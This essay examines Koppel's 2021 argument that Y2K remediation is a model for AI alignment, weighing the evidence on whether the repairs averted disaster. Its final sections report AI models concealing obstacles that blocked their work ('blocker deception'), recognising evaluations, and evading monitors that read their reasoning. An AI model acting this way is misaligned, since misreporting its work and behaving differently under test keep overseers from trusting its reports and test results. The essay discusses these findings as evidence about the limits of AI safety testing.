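# "Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment": a 2021 argument from the millennium bug

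## What was the Y2K problem, and what does the post argue?

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in the way computer programs stored dates. From the 1960s onward, programmers commonly stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1975 became 75 and 00 could mean either 1900 or 2000. During the 1990s, newspapers ran more and more stories about this "millennium bug", warning of power blackouts, failed water supplies and vanished bank records at midnight on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent years finding and repairing faulty systems. When the date came, most things kept working, and people have disagreed ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never that great.

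In 2021 James Koppel, a researcher in programming tools, wrote about the episode in *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Koppel hoped that the world would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, about as well as it had handled the date bug.

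### The date fault

A program that stores years as two digits might calculate a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For somebody born in 1950, it gets 99 − 50 = 49 in 1999, which is correct, but 00 − 50 = −50 in 2000. Comparisons between dates fail for the same reason. A card that expires in 2000 seems to have expired long before 1999, and sorting records from oldest to newest puts those from 2000 first.

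In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the lecture that prompted Koppel's post, Thomas (2017) calls two-digit years a sensible decision for the 1960s, when data was often stored on 80-column punched cards and storage was very expensive. Programmers kept using them after that reason had gone, partly for compatibility with older data but mainly because they did not expect their programs to survive long enough for it to matter. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve and had written such programs in the 1960s and 1970s, reportedly told Congress in 1998, "I'm one of the culprits who created this problem."

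Computers had other date faults too. Many personal computers kept time with a chip that advanced only the two-digit year and stored the century separately, normally as 19. The DOS operating system accepted only dates from 1980 to 2099, so when it read the year as 1900 on one of these machines, it reset the date to 1 April 1980. Some programmers also got the leap year wrong. The year 2000 was a leap year because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Programmers who knew only that every fourth year is a leap year got it right by luck, while those who knew that century years are exceptions but didn't know the 400-year rule got it wrong. And some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file, which would cause errors by 1999 at the latest.

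The fault also affected embedded systems, the computers inside other equipment such as lifts, pumps and factory controllers. According to a UK government report that Thomas cites, there were around 7 billion of them worldwide in 1996. Research the following year found that around 5% failed compliance tests, with far higher rates among the more sophisticated ones. Lifts, for example, keep dates for maintenance and alarms, and Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed.

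### The repairs

Remediation, which meant finding, correcting, replacing and testing these systems, began with an inventory that was often embarrassing. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Many firms did not have the latest source code (the text programmers write) for systems they depended on. Thomas once addressed 60 IT directors from one large British group and found that none were confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. He puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion, but warns that this estimate is not well supported.

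A team that found a fault had three main ways to deal with it. The best was to expand every year to four digits, which removed the ambiguity for good. But this was slow and costly, because a firm had to change its programs, files and databases consistently and in step with every other system that exchanged dates with them, sometimes across a whole supply chain.

Windowing was the cheap alternative. The data kept its two-digit years, and the program inferred the century from a cut-off. With a cut-off of 20, it took 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This cured the sum above, since 00 now meant 2000 and the person born in 1950 came out as 50. It could not last, though. The program reads 19 as 2019, but it reads 20 as 1920, and so the old error comes back twenty years late. The age of the same person shows the difference:

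| Actual year | Two digits, no repair | Windowing, cut-off 20 | Four digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 99 − 50 = 49 | 1999 − 1950 = 49 | 49 |
| 2000 | 00 − 50 = −50 | 2000 − 1950 = 50 | 50 |
| 2019 | 19 − 50 = −31 | 2019 − 1950 = 69 | 69 |
| 2020 | 20 − 50 = −30 | 1920 − 1950 = −30 | 70 |

Programmers using windowing could also easily miss one of the many places that needed the change. Connected systems had to share a cut-off. If one firm used 20 and its supplier used 30, the firm would read a delivery year of 25 as 1925 and the supplier would read it as 2025. Some programmers let the window slide with the current date, which put off the expiry. Still, windowing counted as a proper repair under a British standard of January 1997, which required only that the century be explicit or follow from unambiguous rules.

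The remaining option was to replace the system. Suppliers and consultants often recommended this because, as Thomas says, it made them more profit. Most companies also added new features. Projects overran, and because the deadline was fixed, they went live after too little testing, which caused some of the new systems to fail later.

Koppel acknowledges early in the post that the problem did not end in 2000, since many companies used hacks that put it off by 20 years. Any hack with a date window that closed in 2019 had already expired when he wrote that, so for some systems the success he describes was temporary.

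### The post and the lecture behind it

Koppel writes on LessWrong under the name Darmani. His profile under the same name on Hacker News, a technology forum, links to his personal site and lists a doctorate in programming languages from MIT and 15 years of work on programming tools. His stated life mission is to cut the global cost of software maintenance a hundredfold. He works on the problems of old code, and one of his mentors built tools for transforming programs in the Y2K years. He claims far less expertise in AI. In *All of Darmani's Comments + Replies*, he describes himself as a researcher in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description of what they should do, and elsewhere as "not an AI guy".

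Koppel's readers on LessWrong did not need much persuading that AI was dangerous, and he takes the reasons as known. LessWrong is a group blog at the centre of what its members call the rationalist community, which formed around 2007 out of an interest in biases and decision-making. In a September 2021 essay reproduced in *Publications*, one early member recalled that some of the others had since gone "into AI to try to save the world". Their fear, as *High-level hopes for AI alignment* on the blog Cold Takes describes it, is that AI systems with aims of their own could deceive, manipulate and overpower people, and eventually take over.

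The lecturer, Martyn Thomas, is a British software engineer. He led the international Y2K services of the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche for several years in the 1990s, and was later the final auditor of the Y2K programme at NATS, the UK's air traffic service. He gave the lecture on 4 April 2017 at Gresham College, which offers free education to the public and where he held a chair in Information Technology. Koppel calls him a professor of software engineering. Few people can have seen more of the repair work from the inside, but Thomas also sold it for a living, which is a reason for caution when he says it was necessary. He does criticise his own trade, saying that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to some extent to sell things, and that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

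Koppel opens with a summary that could describe almost any scare. Some people warned of an inevitable catastrophe that would kill millions, few listened, then the whole world seemed to be working on it, and then nothing happened, "or so they say". The millions are Koppel's addition, as Thomas lists many fears but gives no death toll. Koppel then says that quite a lot of critical infrastructure did fail because of the bug, and that we should be glad it failed in testing.

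The rest of the post is mostly quotation from Thomas, which Koppel arranges under headings to tell a story. It starts with early warnings, such as a 104-year-old woman being invited to join a class of four-year-olds. Failures mounted through the 1990s as systems had to handle expiry dates beyond 1999. Companies that tested their systems by setting the clocks forward got alarming results. Auditors also put pressure on companies, telling clients they would need assurances about critical systems before they could approve the accounts. Some things still broke when 2000 arrived, and Koppel reproduces eight of the 33 items on Thomas's list, but the failures did not spread from one system to the next.

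Koppel then turns to people who think none of the work mattered. They point out that countries and companies that invested little also had few problems. Koppel answers with Thomas's explanation that latecomers benefited from tools and corrected products that others had already paid for, but he does not test it further.

Koppel ends the post with some fairly tentative ideas about why Y2K went better than COVID-19. He suggests that specialists did most of the work, the bug did not adapt to attempts to fix it, the job had an end date, and anyone could see how a system would behave in the future by setting its clock forward. He also wonders whether the difference was just that nobody had politicised Y2K, but admits that he was not reading opinion pieces in 1999 and does not know how strong the naysayers were.

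### What Koppel claims about AI

Koppel mentions AI only in the title and in two sentences. In one, he writes that he and many readers fear another international coordination problem in the race for AGI, and that this makes Y2K "an example of history that we should wish to repeat". In the other, he hopes that preventing unaligned AGI will be "more like Y2K and less like COVID".

The title refers to alignment, but the sentence about the race is about coordination, which is a different problem. Every AI company could agree to wait for a safe design and still not have one, or one company could find a safe design and a rival could go ahead without it. Koppel's phrase "preventing unaligned AGI" covers both cases, and he does not say which of them Y2K is supposed to help with. He more likely means coordination, because he describes COVID as a practice run in acting together against a catastrophe,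 which the world failed. "Practice" in the title seems to have the same sense, with Y2K as the run that went well.

Koppel's post offers no method for aligning an AI system, does not claim that alignment is as tractable as repairing dates, and gives no numerical estimates of its difficulty. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, does give such estimates. It compares person-years of effort and concludes that making AI safe is harder than making steam engines safe was, though probably less hard than the Apollo programme, with perhaps 10% to 20% of the work done.

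Koppel's most specific historical claim is about international coordination, but the lecture supports it less than he seems to think. He credits the IY2KCC with recommending sound countermeasures, which he says the World Health Organization did not do for COVID. He expands the initials as "Coordination Committee", but the body was the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which started work under the auspices of the United Nations, with World Bank money, in February 1999. By then there were less than eleven months to go, and most companies had set themselves an internal deadline of December 1998. Governments had begun to cooperate before that (the G8 countries had Y2K on their formal agenda in May 1998), but Thomas does not include the center among his reasons why so little went wrong. He gives more weight to repairs by companies and their suppliers. This is a bit awkward for someone worried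 about a race between countries, who would most want to copy the international part of the story.

Koppel also leaves out how the lecture ends. Thomas calls the repair effort a major success but Y2K itself "a near miss", and he argues that the industry learned little from it. Companies still put cost and speed ahead of robustness and have created new single points of failure, such as widespread dependence on GPS signals. In his view, the risk of catastrophic failure was much higher in 2017 than in 1999. He does draw one lesson close to Koppel's, that people can act with remarkable urgency and coordination once they see that it is essential.

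Koppel argues that we should wish to repeat humanity's success with Y2K, meaning that it would be good if it happened again. Readers could easily take the post to make a larger claim, that massive preparation averts forecast disasters and so would avert one from AI. Koppel encourages this reading somewhat by calling Y2K a "similarly inevitable catastrophe" that humanity beat. That causal claim needs evidence that the disaster would have come without the repairs, and a reason to think that AI resembles a faulty date field in the respects that made repair possible. Koppel relies on Thomas's examples and his account of the latecomers for the first, but he offers no argument for the second, because the comparisons he works through are all with COVID.

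## Did the repair work avert a disaster?

Koppel's view that humanity beat an inevitable catastrophe contains three claims, each bigger and less well supported than the one before. The first is that the date faults were real and would have made some systems fail. The second is that repairing them prevented serious harm, such as unpaid pensions, stopped factories or missed diagnoses. The third is that the repairs prevented a catastrophe in which failures spread from system to system until power, water and banking stopped working.

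### What engineers found before 2000

The best evidence comes from tests that set clocks forward, and Thomas describes several. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut its Sterling Heights assembly plant and turned the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing unusual, and they shut the reactor down. At the Millennium Dome in London, a simulated midnight produced so many errors that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them.

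A clock test comes close to showing what an unrepaired system would have done, so it is better evidence than a forecast. But each of these tests covers only one site, and people mostly retell the alarming ones. Kraft, the food company, tested all its systems and got less dramatic results. It checked 832 programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run production machinery. Only 83 of them, about 10%, used dates at all, and 4% of those had date faults, which is roughly three controllers, or 0.4% of the total. Even three faulty controllers could cause trouble, because Kraft had to stop any process it could not monitor and destroy any food it might have cooked wrongly.

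Embedded systems in general were much safer than people had feared. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, says that in late 1998 and early 1999 forecasters expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The most apocalyptic predictions had depended on these chips failing.

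Engineers did find faults in important systems. The UK Ministry of Defence admitted that a fault in the field equipment that activates its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have stopped them from retaliating against an attack. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have disabled ships' steering and fire detection. BP Exploration told its consultants that finding one error on its oil platforms had justified its whole Y2K programme. Thomas's sources for these cases are uneven. He took the Rapier case from *The Times*, the Coast Guard case from a web page about Y2K, and the BP case from his own consultants, who had found the error.

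### What failed anyway

Many things still went wrong after midnight, but most were trivial. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for supposedly renting a film for 100 years. The most serious harm Thomas describes happened in Britain, one of the better-prepared countries. Nine hospitals used a pathology system called PathLAN, which had worked perfectly for a decade but miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth from January 2000. More than 150 women got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some whose pregnancies were at high risk were told they needed no further testing. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the syndrome. Koppel leaves this case out, although it would have supported his argument better than most of the failures he quotes.

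Koppel's list of real problems in *Y2K* begins with 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. This claim is almost certainly wrong. He copied it from Thomas, whose source was a wire story that has since disappeared from its website.

The American regulator's press releases from that night contradict it. All 103 operating American plants got through safely, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *All Nuclear Facilities in the United States Transition Safely Through Y2K Rollover* (2000). Three had shut down in the day and a half before midnight, but the regulator did not believe Y2K was the cause, it said in *All Nuclear Facilities in Eastern United States Transition Safely Through Y2K Rollover* (2000). One of the three had lost its main transformer. At least seven American reactors had small faults in support systems, such as computers that track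 the weather, according to EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* (2000).

Abroad, every country with nuclear plants told the International Atomic Energy Agency that the rollover had caused no incident affecting safety, according to the IAEA's *No Immediate Y2K Implications for Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2000). Plants could still have shut down safely, but early reports of malfunctions at Japanese plants, such as The Irish Times' *Y2K smooth so far, but dangers lie ahead*, described no effect on power generation.

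The number 15 probably began as a count of glitches. Modern Power Systems reported that the European Atomic Forum had counted 16 at nuclear plants worldwide, mostly in monitoring and data transfer. Seven were in the United States, five in Japan, two in Spain and two in the UK. The UK is not on Thomas's list, and leaving it out gives 14. The Senate committee also recorded a nuclear power system failure in Ukraine, according to Deseret News' *Leap day arrives with few computer glitches worldwide* (2000), which would bring the total to 15.

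### The case that most of the money was wasted

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 1999 that people were overstating the danger. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted. He would have repaired a few mission-critical systems in advance, such as aircraft navigation, because they must run without a break. For nearly everything else he recommends "fix on failure", which means repairing faults after they appear.

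Quiggin's main evidence comes from countries and organisations that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country's repairs covered only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, but neither country had serious trouble. Small firms and schools that had not prepared reopened in January with few problems, if any. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which led the American effort, had worried about the country's more than 23 million small businesses. It suggested afterwards that firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. In surveys before the rollover, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had heard about almost none of them. Quiggin takes the Council's explanation as an admission that most small businesses did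 fine by fixing systems only after they failed, and it is hard to read it any other way.

He also argues that the world had enough evidence by mid-1999 to stop worrying. Many financial systems work with future dates, and for many organisations the 2000 financial year began during 1999, so failures should have been spread over time. The consultants Gartner estimated that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate was that none would fail in 2000 either, even without any more repairs.

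This clever argument proves less than it seems to. By 1999 firms had spent years repairing systems that use future dates, so that work might explain the lack of failures. Also, a controller that reads only the current date wouldn't reveal a fault a year early. Gartner itself expected failures in embedded systems to spike at the rollover, as a chart reprinted by the Senate committee shows.

Quiggin argues separately that any embedded system that depended on the date would already have failed when a battery change reset it. He adds that engineers design critical equipment to fail safely. For example, level crossing gates close when the power fails. Kraft's results mostly support him. The Swedish reactor failed safely by switching itself off, but losing several reactors on the same January night would still be a problem for a country's power supply.

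His argument about leap years is weaker. He says they must have caused many date errors, all of them too minor to be worth reporting, but one wrecked equipment. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of the year, the control software at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366 and got zero. It could accept only a positive number, so the whole system shut down. (The account that Thomas quotes first places the plant in Western Australia and later in New Zealand.) A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard what had happened and overrode the system by hand.

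Quiggin, who thinks the danger was small, blames incentives for how much organisations spent. Managers who argued for fix on failure stood to gain little if it saved money and would take the blame if something broke, while those who wanted everything checked risked almost nothing, because a quiet January would look like proof that the checking had worked. The risk of lawsuits strengthened these incentives, especially in the United States, because jurors could easily understand the date bug and would have had little sympathy for a company that knew about it and chose to wait. Congress passed a law in July 1999 to discourage frivolous Y2K claims. Quiggin thinks the risk of lawsuits helps to explain why the panic was confined to English-speaking countries, which share a tradition of such litigation.

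Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, notes that people often cite the large sums knowledgeable executives spent on the problem as evidence that it was real. But he argues that those executives had good reasons to spend the money whether or not the threat was serious. If he is right, the amount they spent is weak evidence of how great the danger was.

Fix on failure depends on somebody noticing the failure, and the hospitals using PathLAN did not notice theirs. Quiggin doesn't address this weakness. Many failures at once would also be harder to fix than the same number spread over a year. A reader who had written laboratory software in the late 1990s made this point in a comment on Quiggin's blog post *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, published 25 years after the rollover. Blood samples perish and some tests are urgent, so a laboratory that stops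 for a few days also has a backlog to clear. Quiggin agreed that the repairs had been a success for programmers with mission-critical systems, but he objected to what everybody else had to do. He had sat on the board of a government organisation that mainly produced reports, and the official advice extended to checking whether its microwave ovens were compliant.

### Did Italy really do nothing?

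Thomas answers the argument about Italy by saying that latecomers benefited from what early spenders had paid for. His main evidence is the falling price of repairs. In 1996 a repair cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected that to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools brought it down to a few pennies. Thomas takes these figures almost word for word from the final report of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000). The Center was also defending its own work, so his account is not independent confirmation.

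Quiggin replies that this fits badly with the standard story, in which engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices. A tool that scans program code doesn't help with checking a pump controller. He also asks why Australia didn't wait too if waiting was so cheap.

The device problem has a fairly good answer. Engineers had to check everything at first because nobody knew which models were faulty. Once they had identified those models and published the results, others could go straight to the vulnerable equipment. If Kraft's three bad controllers were of a known type, for instance, the next food company could look for that type and skip the other 829. Umpleby adds that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused most concern, the ones that balance loads in power, water and gas networks. In Italy, he says, when the government's coordinator finally began to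 check with the main utilities, they told him the problem had been fixed. Multinational companies had apparently been working with them for some time without anyone telling the government.

Waiting is harder to defend as a policy for everyone, since somebody had to do the early testing. But it could have worked for any one country, and Thomas has no adequate answer to Quiggin's question about Australia.

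Spending figures also contradict the idea that Italy did nothing. The International Y2K Cooperation Center used data from the research firm IDC to estimate what each country spent in 1999, then divided that by the country's number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how much technology it had to repair.

| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
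| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Italy spent about half as much per line as the United States, which is still a substantial amount. This comparison understates the gap, though, because the Americans had started years earlier. IDC put total American spending at $134 billion, or almost $780 per line, while Italy probably spent little before 1999. Bulgaria would be a better example for Quiggin, because it spent $2 per line, compared with $318 in Sweden, and had no known disaster.

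Many countries and organisations used the even cheaper fix of setting their computers' clocks back, and the Senate committee believed that most fixes outside the United States were of this kind. Others stopped using the faulty computers. A power station in Kazakhstan could not afford to replace its own, so its staff ran it by hand from 1 January, according to Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000).

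Countries that reported few or no failures also had more than they admitted. The Senate committee found 32 countries that had reported no incidents to the international center, even though reliable news services had reported incidents in them. The committee's own list of failures, which it could not verify, includes failed court computers in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari that lost its 1999 data, and malfunctions at more than 15% of French small businesses. These failures were nuisances, and people dealt with them as they came up.

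Italy therefore looks rather like a trial of the policy Quiggin recommends. It repaired its most important systems and mostly left the rest until they failed. Italy's experience is good evidence against checking every microwave oven, but it doesn't show that the critical repairs were unnecessary.

Nobody knows how much the world could have saved by doing the same. Thomas puts the cost at $300 billion to $500 billion, which is close to two estimates that the Senate committee cites, $320 billion from IDC and $500 billion from a *Newsweek* journalist. Organisations never agreed on how to count the cost, and some of the money went on new equipment they would have bought later anyway. Quiggin complains that governments did not try to weigh costs against benefits afterwards. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its official account of the programme was 17 pages long.

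### Prevention or false alarm?

Successful prevention leaves little visible damage, so the danger looks small in hindsight, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. Less than 12 hours after the new year reached the US mainland, officials were taking questions about whether people had exaggerated the threat, according to UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000). John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council, answered that without the work, systems in telecommunications and finance "would simply have not functioned".

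He may well have been right, but the morning would have been just as quiet if the alarm had been false, and the people who ordered the repairs could have said the same thing. Telling prevention from a false alarm requires evidence from systems that nobody had repaired. Before the date, testers could set such systems' clocks forward to see whether they failed. Afterwards, one can look at the countries and firms that did little, allowing for clock rollbacks and help from suppliers.

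The faults that engineers missed also help show what the repairs prevented. Umpleby describes a conference of Y2K managers in January 2000 where 80% of failures were reported to have been insignificant, 16% to have caused brief interruptions and 4% to have caused significant ones. Engineers had corrected many thousands of faults by then. If 4% of those would also have caused significant interruptions, the repairs prevented at least hundreds, and the true share was probably higher because organisations generally repaired their most important systems first. Conditions that night also limited the harm from the failures that did occur. A lot of equipment was switched off, and by one report electricity use was a third of normal, so when some power equipment failed, other plants could cover for it.

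The most plausible route to disaster was in Russia and Ukraine. In the spring of 1999, monitoring systems at their nuclear reactors were not Y2K compliant, and without repairs the operators would have had to shut the reactors down. A reactor stays hot for months after shutdown and needs electricity to pump its cooling water. The other power stations could not have supplied both the reactors and the population through the winter. Western and local engineers repaired the essential equipment in time. Without the repairs, a cold, dark winter would still have been more likely than a meltdown, because Russian policy was to supply the reactors first. The plants' critical safety systems were also analog and therefore immune to the bug, according to *Year 2000 rolls smoothly by Soviet-designed reactors*, from the US Energy Department's INSP project.

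That is enough to make serious harm very likely without the repairs, but not a worldwide catastrophe. Quiggin does quote Koskinen as saying, after the rollover, that without the last two years of work "the world as we knew it would end". For that to happen, failures would have had to spread.

Thomas gives five reasons why so little went wrong, and Koppel leaves out two of them. One is that systems were less tightly linked than people had feared, so supply chains could absorb some failures. The other is that people had somewhat exaggerated the threat, for which Thomas blames his own trade, headline seekers, religious sects and people who thought exaggeration was needed to get anyone to act. Koppel was probably not trying to hide this, since he quotes Thomas elsewhere on suppliers who forced needless upgrades on their customers. But the reasons he quotes all credit repairs, while the two he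 omits would have limited the damage even if nobody had repaired anything.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center had a strong incentive to make the threat sound large, but its findings also suggest that many Y2K failures did little harm. Operators of critical infrastructure dealt with the Y2K problems they had without interrupting service, and a "failure" in embedded equipment often meant only that managers got wrong information. The center still believed that Y2K would have caused serious disruption if the world had ignored it, but conceded that the full extent of the threat "will never be known".

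## Why was Y2K fixable, and does that carry over to AI?

However large the disaster they prevented, engineers finished most of an enormous repair job by a fixed deadline, even though software projects rarely finish on time. Koppel wanted to know why the world managed this but handled COVID so badly, for which he gives humanity "a solid F".

### The comparison with COVID

Koppel first argues in *Y2K* that the date bug was fixable because software specialists could do the repairs, whereas COVID required nearly everyone to change how they lived. He immediately adds that many ordinary people had to upgrade something too. Windows 95 was not compliant, and in June 1998 the building company Bovis warned the owners of 870 buildings that their heating, ventilation or alarms might fail. Still, replacing some software or a heating controller is much easier than staying at home for months.

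He also points out that the bug did not adapt to repairs. Once a bank had repaired its systems, it could send its consultants home. No "Y2K-Delta" would undo their work, as the Delta variant had undone progress against the coronavirus in 2021. The closest parallel he finds to the fear of endless lockdowns is the fear that suppliers would use similar scares to sell upgrades forever. Repairs could still go wrong. The Pentagon's own faulty fix stopped it from processing any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours at the rollover, but this was an ordinary mistake, and the problem ended once engineers corrected it.

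Koppel's last reason is the clock test, which let people see what would happen to their own systems if they did nothing. He suggests that politicians might have acted differently if they could have seen on 1 March 2020 the lockdowns and deaths that were coming. One commenter on the post thought the test "must've been the decisive factor", because decisions become much easier when people can learn quickly and with little effort what each choice would lead to.

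That is probably close to the truth for a single firm, although "cheaply and quickly" is generous. Chrysler had to stop a car factory to run its test. According to Thomas, some industrial devices kept time with their own clocks, so moving the main clock forward would not necessarily expose their faults. Some PCs could also lose the date if they were running a time-critical program at exactly midnight, which an ordinary test might not reproduce. A test at one factory also couldn't show whether failures would spread from firm to firm, which governments most needed to know.

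A bigger problem with calling the test decisive is that managers could learn from it only after somebody had made them look. Anyone could have set a clock forward in 1990, but most firms didn't. A May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations found that 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the date problem, compared with 15% of senior managers, and that only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

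### Auditors, Visa and the United Nations

Auditors did much to get company boards to act on Y2K. Koppel describes their role in his post but leaves it out of his list of reasons, though it may be the most useful part for anyone who wants to repeat the success. By 1997 most audit firms had written to their clients about Y2K. An auditor has to judge whether a company can stay in business, and a company that could not take orders or pay its staff in January 2000 might not survive. The letters therefore turned a technical worry into a threat to the annual accounts, which directors could not leave to the IT department. Thomas says the letters set off a flurry of activity, and he concludes more generally that changes to audit standards and regulation get boards' attention.

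About 10% of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle expiry dates after 1999. Visa asked its member banks to stop issuing cards with those dates temporarily, then prepared to fine banks that had not fixed the problem. Thomas puts the fines at up to £10,000 a month, and Koppel repeats the figure, but the newspaper report that Thomas quotes gives a range of £600 to £100,000, depending on volume. A year after its first deadline, Visa estimated that 1.3 million outlets worldwide still had the fault.

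These fines matter because a bank's own interest was not quite enough to make it fix its terminals. A bank with faulty terminals lost some business, but it also inconvenienced shopkeepers and cardholders and damaged Visa's reputation. Visa could fine the bank for this harm because the bank needed Visa's network.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which Koppel credits with sound countermeasures, had no such power. It opened only in February 1999, and in its final report it says that it "did not solve the Y2K problem" and that it made the people who were solving it more efficient. Its budget was $1 million, according to the 1999 news story *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000*, while it estimated private spending on Y2K worldwide at $200 billion.

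The center mostly collected information and passed it on. It sent bulletins about every ten days to more than 400 correspondents in over 170 countries, and it helped run 45 regional conferences. After the rollover it gathered reports of what had broken, and 142 countries had sent them in by 4 January, according to *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. One outage discussed on the call was a failed temperature gauge at an aluminium facility in Venezuela, where staff continued the work by hand.

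In 1997 the World Bank started a programme to alert other countries, and an OECD (1998) report describes international work on repairs, testing and contingency plans already under way in many areas. The center came out of a United Nations meeting in December 1998, attended by representatives of more than 120 countries. It deserves credit for helping countries that started late, but Koppel's contrast with the World Health Organization makes it sound as if the world was following the center's instructions.

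The center's explanation of why countries cooperated is more helpful than its list of achievements. The bug threatened all of them, and a country gained little from fixing its own systems if the neighbours that supplied its gas or bought its goods failed to fix theirs. Few countries, if any, stood to gain from leaving the bug in place.

### Three years or three weeks

None of the commenters doubted that the bug was real, but they disagreed about why the repairs had succeeded. One thought the timetable explained it. By this account, organisations had three years, from 1997 to 1999, which was enough time to adjust budgets, write purchase orders and hire programmers. No single system took longer than some weeks to repair, and an organisation could choose when in those years to do it. With COVID, by contrast, governments had about three weeks in March 2020 to decide what to do, and everybody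 then had to keep following the measures indefinitely.

The commenter adds that acid rain and ozone depletion were also problems that companies could solve with a single investment, made at some point over several years. Greenhouse gases are a mixed case. People are making the single investments needed to build solar power stations, but they are not paying the permanent cost of removing as much carbon dioxide as burning fuel adds.

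Koppel, writing as Darmani, replied that the Y2K work at General Motors sounded like it took more than a few weeks. He cited Thomas's account, in which the company's European work alone needed so many consultants that Deloitte rented an aircraft hangar and rooms in nearby hotels for them.

This doesn't really answer the commenter, who was talking about individual systems, not a whole corporation. Suppose a company has 2,000 systems and each needs two weeks of work. One programmer would need 4,000 weeks, but 100 programmers could finish in 40. One would expect a hangar full of consultants if the job was huge in total but easy to divide. A company could also finish such a job faster by spending more money, which is not true of every problem.

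The commenter's date range is too narrow, though. The New York Stock Exchange had finished its Y2K project by December 1996, after seven years and $30 million, so it must have started in about 1989. Organisations that saw the problem early had a decade to fix it. This widens the contrast with COVID and supports the commenter's general point that Y2K was easier because there was time. However, Y2K was not always a one-time expense, since firms that chose windowing had to come back to the problem later.

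### A known fault with a known repair

Koppel and his commenters compare Y2K with COVID and the environment, but they don't compare it with AI feature by feature, so the comparisons with AI from here on are not theirs.

The most obvious difference between Y2K and AI alignment is that programmers knew what was wrong in Y2K. Bosch (2017), in *The Y2K Issue and Implications for Future International Cooperation*, calls it a technical problem that people readily understood, even though the links between systems were complex. Programmers also knew how to fix it. The British standard of January 1997 consisted of four short rules that a competent programmer could use to check whether a program complied, and nobody has written comparable rules for alignment.

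In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a report claiming that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined that claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. That is a bit like declaring a computer safe from Y2K because it doesn't yet control anything important, and this reason will stop being reassuring as the models improve.

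Some AI faults resemble date bugs in that engineers can describe, measure and reduce them. OpenAI's November 2026 release announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that these models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's document about the models' risks, calls this behaviour "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce it.

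So there was a specific fault and a partial repair. But one kind of behaviour improved in the new models while another got worse, a problem Y2K engineers rarely faced. Koppel describes steady progress in the 1990s towards every system complying. AI companies, by contrast, keep replacing their systems and have to repeat the checks on each new one.

### A test the system cannot recognise

The analogy with AI fails most badly on the clock test. An engineer who set a computer's clock to 31 December 1999 could watch it handle midnight much as it would on the night itself. The program did not detect that the date was false, and it would have behaved the same way if it had.

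AI developers can't assume that a system will behave the same way in a test as in real use. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The Y2K equivalent would be a pump controller that could detect when an engineer had changed the clock, ran perfectly during the test and then stopped at the real midnight. If such controllers had been common, years of testing would have taught Chrysler and everyone else very little.

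These results do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra is hiding dangerous aims, since a model may recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have done anyway. But they do make good test results harder to interpret. OpenAI had already added a similar caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It advised readers to consider its test results together with the remaining failures, the findings about test recognition and the limits of its monitoring.

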